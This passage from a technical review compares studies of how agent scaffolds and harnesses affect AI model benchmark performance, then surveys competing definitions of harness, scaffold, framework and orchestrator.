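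The 40-fold figure is probably too high. With Qwen, Goose's total comes to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or roughly 750 per turn. An agent normally resends its instructions and history every turn, which should take far more tokens than that. Goose reports only one total, which may leave out repeated text that the other two harnesses count. Vats and Golev also list differences in how tokens are counted as a possible part of the explanation.

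The small gap in success rates is uncertain too. With 50 tasks, the data are compatible with anything from no difference to an 18-point advantage for OpenCode over Goose on MiniMax. The gap also varied by type of task. On tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, OpenHands-SDK succeeded 69% of the time and the other two 38%, though each harness made only 16 attempts.

METR (2026) also found no clear difference in success between its own general-purpose scaffolds and two companies' coding products. People had asked whether METR's scaffolds put models at a disadvantage, since the companies had spent much more effort on their products. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a plain loop of acting and reading the result. It ran GPT-5 in both OpenAI's Codex and Triframe, in which some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them.

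METR measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a skilled human. It resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

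Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage because they are mainly for working with a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. METR had also matched each model with whichever of its own two scaffolds did better in preliminary measurements, so the products were compared with a strong baseline.

### Where the differences are larger

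Starace found much wider gaps. The study used GAIA, a set of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. Five models tried 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times each, with three scaffolds. One scaffold was the plain ReAct loop, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before starting.

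On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, excluding runs that a software fault had stopped. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points either way.

Differences in tools may explain part of the Opus gap. The ReAct agent had a web browser it had to operate page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, although Starace had planned to give all three the same tools. The models also ran with their built-in reasoning turned off, so a scaffold that made them plan could make up for planning they would normally do without it. Either factor could help explain why ReAct did badly here but was competitive in METR's test.

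Other comparisons fall between these results. Vats and Golev cite scores showing that Claude Opus 4.5 got 52.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one harness and 57.8% with another. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that analysed the public leaderboard for the same test, found that when one model was run with different harnesses, the gaps in its scores were mostly well beyond the margin of error. It also found that a good harness didn't make up for a weak model. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which includes tasks such as moving objects and using tools, changing the harness shifted a model's success rate by up to 12 points.

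The performance gap between scaffolds depends heavily on which ones researchers compare. A good scaffold has a much larger advantage over a poor one than over another good one, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow as researchers add more scaffolds to the comparison. The token budget also affects the gap, because an agent that wastes tokens only costs more to run under a generous limit but fails under a tight one.

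Gundlach and colleagues looked at the cost and accuracy of 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many of its models with more than one scaffold. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so the switch was worth roughly two years of progress. But the comparison depends on the one general scaffold used as the baseline, and some specialist scaffolds may be too closely fitted to their tests.

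On GAIA, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others. On most of the leaderboard's tests, it substantially changed how the models ranked, so a ranking made with one scaffold may not hold for another.

### Whether better models need less scaffolding

A common view is that engineers find a scaffolding technique that helps, and developers then train the next model to use it without being told. Herd came to recognise that this had happened with step-by-step reasoning, though in 2024 Aschenbrenner still listed the failure to think before speaking among the things that hobbled models. When a model no longer needs the support, this resembles fading.

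Scaffolding that helps one model may hurt a more capable one. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) tested two prompts on school maths problems. One asked the model to think step by step. The other added strict rules, including not to use outside common sense. The rules helped GPT-4o, which got 97 of 100 problems right with them and 93 without. GPT-5 did worse with the rules, getting 94.00% of 1,317 problems right, compared with 96.36% without them.

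This is limited evidence about scaffolds because Khan tested prompts rather than agent software and ran each problem once. There is also some doubt about which model Khan tested, since the paper gives a version name for GPT-5 dated October 2024, about ten months before OpenAI released that model. Confusingly, Khan calls the plain prompt "Scaffolding".

Starace tested the idea more directly, after predicting that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to their scaffold. On the easier questions, the three Claude models fitted that prediction once Starace removed the faulty runs. On the harder questions, however, Opus, the most capable of the three, gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds. A strong model may not need help with an easy question, but may make better use of a planner on a hard one.

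The form of the scaffold still matters for newer models. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compared two ways for GPT-6 Astra to control a robot. Agents that wrote code had a 14% higher success rate than agents that called tools one at a time, and used 65% fewer tokens. For example, to put a can of soup in a basket, the code-writing agent needed 8 calls to the model, while the tool-calling agent needed 21.

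Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so. They suggest that a company can train a model inside its own scaffold while adjusting the scaffold to the model. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of the leaderboard's tests, which is consistent with this, though the data can't show that joint training was the reason.

If companies do train models this way, outsiders will find it harder to elicit what the models can do. METR tested Codex with the ordinary GPT-5, and acknowledged that GPT-5-Codex, a version specialized for coding, might be much better at using Codex. Even a tester with a good general scaffold could underestimate a model that had learned to work in a different one.

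## Harness, framework and scaffold: competing definitions

METR calls the software it puts around a model a scaffold, while OpenAI and Anthropic call the software in Codex and Claude Code a harness. Some writers treat the two words as synonyms. Others distinguish them but disagree about how they differ.

### From armour to agents

Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word to the Old French *harneis*, meaning equipment or armour. It entered English around 1300 as a word for fighting gear and soon also meant the straps that connect a horse to a cart. By the 1690s people were using the verb figuratively to mean controlling a force to get useful work out of it.

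Programmers later used "test harness" for the scripts and stand-in components that run a piece of code under controlled conditions. Machine learning researchers then used "evaluation harness" for software that runs a model or agent through set tests and records the scores. The newest sense is the agent harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. Macedo sees the same metaphor in all of these, with the model as a strong horse that needs steering. Historical dictionaries support the early dates, but Macedo cites only a modern glossary for the test harness, so the step from horses to software is plausible but not documented.

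Evaluation harnesses and agent harnesses are easy to confuse because a single test can involve both. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) write that an evaluation harness wraps an agent, while an agent harness wraps a model. Suppose researchers test a coding agent on a bug from SWE-bench. The evaluation harness passes the bug report to the agent. The agent harness calls the model, runs the commands in its replies and sends back the output, repeating this until the model submits a fix. The evaluation harness then runs the project's tests and records whether the fix worked.

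Macedo distinguishes the two by what they loop over. An evaluation harness loops over tasks, while an agent harness loops over the steps within one task. Macedo also separates them by time, with the evaluation harness acting only after the agent has finished. This works less well, because in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, the evaluation harness also supplies instructions and tools and records every step.

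### How the agent sense spread

By October 2025 Anthropic was describing its Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, as based on "the agent harness that powers Claude Code". It published an article on harnesses for long-running agents on 26 November, according to *Agent Harness in 2026*, a blog post comparing companies' uses of the term. Anthropic may not have been the first company to use it.

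In its January 2026 article, Anthropic defined an "agent harness (or scaffold)" as the system that lets a model act as an agent. Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, in which Bolin (2026) wrote that the Codex harness provides "the core agent loop and execution logic". Bolin also wrote "our agent (or 'harness')", which makes the harness the whole agent rather than a part of it.

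The phrase "harness engineering" became popular in February. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) described how a small team at OpenAI had Codex write a product of about a million lines of code, none of it written by hand. Outside the title, Lopopolo used the word "harness" only once, when listing "evaluation harnesses" among the things Codex wrote. He used the older word for the engineers' own work, writing that discipline now "shows up more in the scaffolding rather than the code".

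Böckeler noticed this six days later in *Harness Engineering* (2026). She suggested that the title was an afterthought, inspired by a recent blog post by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, and wrote that the term was about two weeks old. Barbaste and colleagues also say that Hashimoto used the term first, in passing, and that Vivek Trivedy of the software company LangChain defined it. In *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), the engineer Addy Osmani instead credits Trivedy with coining it. Böckeler's date supports Hashimoto, since she was writing three weeks before Trivedy's best-known post on it.

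Trivedy's post *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". The harness is everything other than the model, including prompts, tools, the file system and the sandbox (an isolated place to run code). The formula is easy to remember, but it defines the harness only as what is left over. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adopts the formula but counts the choice of model as part of the harness, so replacing the model also changes the harness.

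*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for the sudden interest. Developers first tried to improve performance by changing a model's weights, then its prompts, and by 2026 increasingly the software around it. Engineers working on that software had good reason to want a name for it.

Companies have not settled on one meaning of "harness", even internally. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic credited earlier gains to "prompt engineering and harness design", which suggests that prompts lie outside the harness. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, published in April, the harness is just the loop that calls Claude and routes its tool calls. The sandbox and the log of past events are separate parts. Trivedy, by contrast, puts the sandbox inside the harness. *Agent Harness in 2026* reports that Microsoft defines an agent harness as "runtime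 scaffolding". It found no definition from a standards body that all the companies follow.

### Four definitions

Someone at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked online what "harness" and "scaffold" meant after hearing many explanations they could not reconcile at a machine learning conference in spring 2026. Hugging Face responded with a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Its definitions conflict with those in Barbaste and colleagues' source-code study of eleven coding agents. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) prefer a single word for everything, and Macedo sets conditions that a harness has to meet.

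| Source | Scaffold | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Instructions, tool descriptions, rules for reading the model's replies, and management of context | The loop that runs the model, carries out the actions it requests and ends the run |
| Barbaste and colleagues | Structural code, including the loop | The finished product that contains this code |
| Gertler and colleagues | In other writers' usage, what developers assemble before the run | All the software between the model and its environment |
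| Macedo | No definition | A layer with a loop, tools, context management and control |

Hugging Face's glossary puts the loop in the harness, while the source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues puts it in the scaffold. If an engineer reports having rewritten the scaffold, a reader of the glossary will think of new instructions, and a reader of the study will think of a new loop. Neither source is strict about the distinction. Hugging Face notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model, and thinks the distinction matters most when people need to consider the parts separately, as in training. Barbaste and colleagues call the words near-synonyms in practice, and their harness contains the scaffold, so the loop is part of both.

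Some writers use "scaffold" for what developers prepare in advance, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the tool definitions, and "harness" for the program that then runs the agent. Gertler and colleagues reject this distinction because the program rebuilds or extends the prepared material during the run.

Codex illustrates their point. Bolin explains that if the user moves to a different folder partway through a conversation, Codex adds a message describing the new location. Some outside services can also change their list of tools while the agent is working. But Codex leaves the beginning of the prompt unchanged where it can, because OpenAI's servers can then reuse earlier computation, and changing the tools prevents this reuse. Developers thus have a practical reason to prepare some material in advance and keep it unchanged, even though the boundary is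 not firm.

Macedo's definition is the most demanding. A system is an agent harness if and only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- Loop: the model reasons, acts and observes the result while the task is under way, and what it observes affects the next step.
- Tools: the model can change something outside itself, for example by editing a file. Being able to read is not enough.
- Context management: the choice of what enters and leaves the prompt depends on the content. Cutting old text because the context window is full doesn't count.
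- Control: at least one check or limit works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on the number of tool calls.

### GPT-4-simple under the four definitions

None of these sources discusses GPT-4-simple, the agent that ARC Evals built from GPT-4, a reasoning prompt and a command line. Applying their wording to its parts gives the following result:

| Part | Hugging Face | Barbaste and colleagues | Gertler and colleagues | Macedo |
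|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with instructions and permitted actions | Scaffold | Unclear, as it is text rather than code | Harness (scaffold in the older usage) | Not a condition in itself |
| Code that finds the command in the model's reply | Scaffold | Scaffold | Harness | Part of the tools |
| Code that runs the command | Harness | Scaffold | Harness | Tools: met |
| Loop that calls the model again | Harness | Scaffold | Harness | Loop: met |
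| Rule that drops the oldest actions | Scaffold, though the glossary also gives this job to the harness | Scaffold | Harness | Context management: not met |
| Human approval of risky actions | Harness | Harness | Harness | Control: met |
| Virtual machine | Neither, as it is the environment | Harness | Harness | Control: met |

The approval step is the only one that Hugging Face, Barbaste and Gertler all clearly count as part of the harness. The code that finds a command and the code that runs it are adjacent steps in the same program, but Hugging Face's definitions place only one of them in the harness.

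The entries for Barbaste and colleagues depend on how literally one takes "shipped". ARC Evals built GPT-4-simple for an experiment, not as a product, so on a literal reading it could have a scaffold and no harness. But Barbaste and colleagues also define a harness more broadly as everything except the model, which includes every part in the table.

Under Macedo's conditions, GPT-4-simple is not an agent harness, because it drops old actions and moves long outputs to files without regard to what they contain. A more generous reading would count the model's choice to open a saved file, which depends on whether it thinks the contents will help. But then any agent with a command for reading files would meet the condition, so the condition would exclude very little.

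### Harnesses that fail the test

Macedo applied the conditions to six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, and all six passed. Macedo acknowledges that this proves little, because the agents were chosen as known harnesses. The conditions also excluded code autocomplete and a pipeline that always runs the same steps in the same order. These are easy cases, since few people would call either an agent harness.

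Mini-SWE-Agent is harder to classify. It is a research program of about 100 lines, with a single loop, a single command-line tool, and limits on cost and the number of steps. It keeps its entire history in the prompt, so it fails Macedo's condition on context. Barbaste and colleagues say they adopt the core of Macedo's definition, but they still count it among their eleven harnesses. They add that its reported results on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the figures come from different models and dates. These results are evidence against Macedo's claim that a loop isn't viable without context management, at least for tasks that fit in the context window.

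If the condition were relaxed so that cutting text by size was enough, GPT-4-simple would meet it, but Mini-SWE-Agent would still fail because it never cuts any text.

An ordinary chatbot more clearly fails Macedo's condition on tools, because the model can't change anything outside the conversation. Yet Trivedy points out that a chat program wraps the model in a loop that stores earlier messages and adds new ones, and calls this a harness that every reader has already used. Macedo's condition would also exclude an agent that searches the web and answers questions but has no such ability. Gertler and colleagues use a web research agent as their main example of a harness, and it might meet the condition only because it also saves notes to a folder.

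The control condition is hard to apply consistently. Macedo says printing a log doesn't count, because it doesn't affect the run. But Aider, one of the six coding agents, meets the condition because it saves each edit in version control, a history of changes that lets a person undo them. A saved edit doesn't affect the run either until somebody undoes it.

Macedo's conditions therefore describe a well-developed coding harness better than they describe how people use the word. They are more useful as a checklist for engineers than as a definition, because an agent with no control independent of the model has a weakness whatever the software is called.

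### Frameworks

An agent framework, such as LangChain or AutoGen, is a library that developers import to build an agent. Barbaste and colleagues contrast this with a harness, which a developer works inside. Someone who uses Claude Code to fix a bug is working in a harness. Someone who imports LangChain to write a customer service agent is using a framework, and the finished agent will need its own harness.

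Barbaste and colleagues examined about four million lines of code and found that none of the eleven agents ran on a general-purpose framework. The agents' developers had written their own loops. A team can therefore build a successful coding harness without a framework, though the same may not be true of other kinds of agent.

The difference between a harness and a framework is also becoming less clear. LangChain has released a harness, Deep Agents, built on one of its frameworks. Anthropic started with a harness, Claude Code's, and made its parts available in the Claude Agent SDK, which developers import much like a framework. According to *Agent Harness in 2026*, Microsoft now includes an agent harness in its Agent Framework.

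Macedo instead places a framework above the harness, where it assigns roles to agents and passes messages between them. Macedo calls a library that only provides the pieces for building an agent a software development kit (SDK). If the library also includes a working loop with context management and control, Macedo counts it as a harness.

### Orchestrators

In Hugging Face's usage, an orchestrator coordinates several agents, each with its own harness. The term can also describe an agent that calls on other agents. In this sense, ARC Evals' GPT-4-delegate, which had subagents, would be an orchestrator whenever it delegated part of a task.

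Barbaste and colleagues use the word for software that runs harnesses but has no editing loop of its own. Their example is Databricks's Omnigent, which can run harnesses from eleven companies. They also call it a "meta-harness". Anthropic uses that term for its Managed Agents service, which provides storage and a place to run code for whatever harness a customer needs. The service hosts harnesses but doesn't have to coordinate them with one another.

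Macedo uses "orchestrator" in yet another sense, for something that runs a fixed series of steps, whether or not it involves more than one agent. It isn't a harness, because the results of one step don't change which step comes next. Millidge's book-summarizing program fits this description, though he called it a scaffolded system.

Some researchers still use "scaffold" this broadly. Barbaste and colleagues discuss Rombaut's study of thirteen coding-agent scaffolds, including Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, repairing it and checking the repair. Agentless is a scaffold in Rombaut's usage but not an agent harness under Macedo's definition.

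### Scaffolding made of project files

Addy Osmani also uses "scaffolding" for something outside the program that runs the model. In an undated page called *Scaffolding*, he defines it as everything people put in place before a coding agent starts work, including project templates, tests, documentation and linting rules, which check code for errors and style. He compares it to a trellis that guides a climbing plant. If the agent writes code that breaks a rule, an automatic check catches it and the agent can correct it.

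This is closer to the Ruby on Rails sense of starter code. Lopopolo uses the word similarly for the "initial scaffold" of the OpenAI team's project, which included its folder structure and formatting rules. Codex generated this scaffold from a few existing templates.

Osmani uses "scaffolding" inconsistently. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, it means the prompts, tools and other software around the model, but as used on Osmani's other page, it would include the OpenAI team's linting rules and documentation. Böckeler describes those rules and documentation as parts of a harness. Gertler and colleagues exclude the code that an agent is modifying from the harness, which would seem to leave out files in the same project.

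AGENTS.md shows why the boundary is hard to draw. Developers keep this file in the project folder to explain how an agent should work there. When the agent starts, the harness copies the file into the prompt, so it is part of both the project and the model's instructions.
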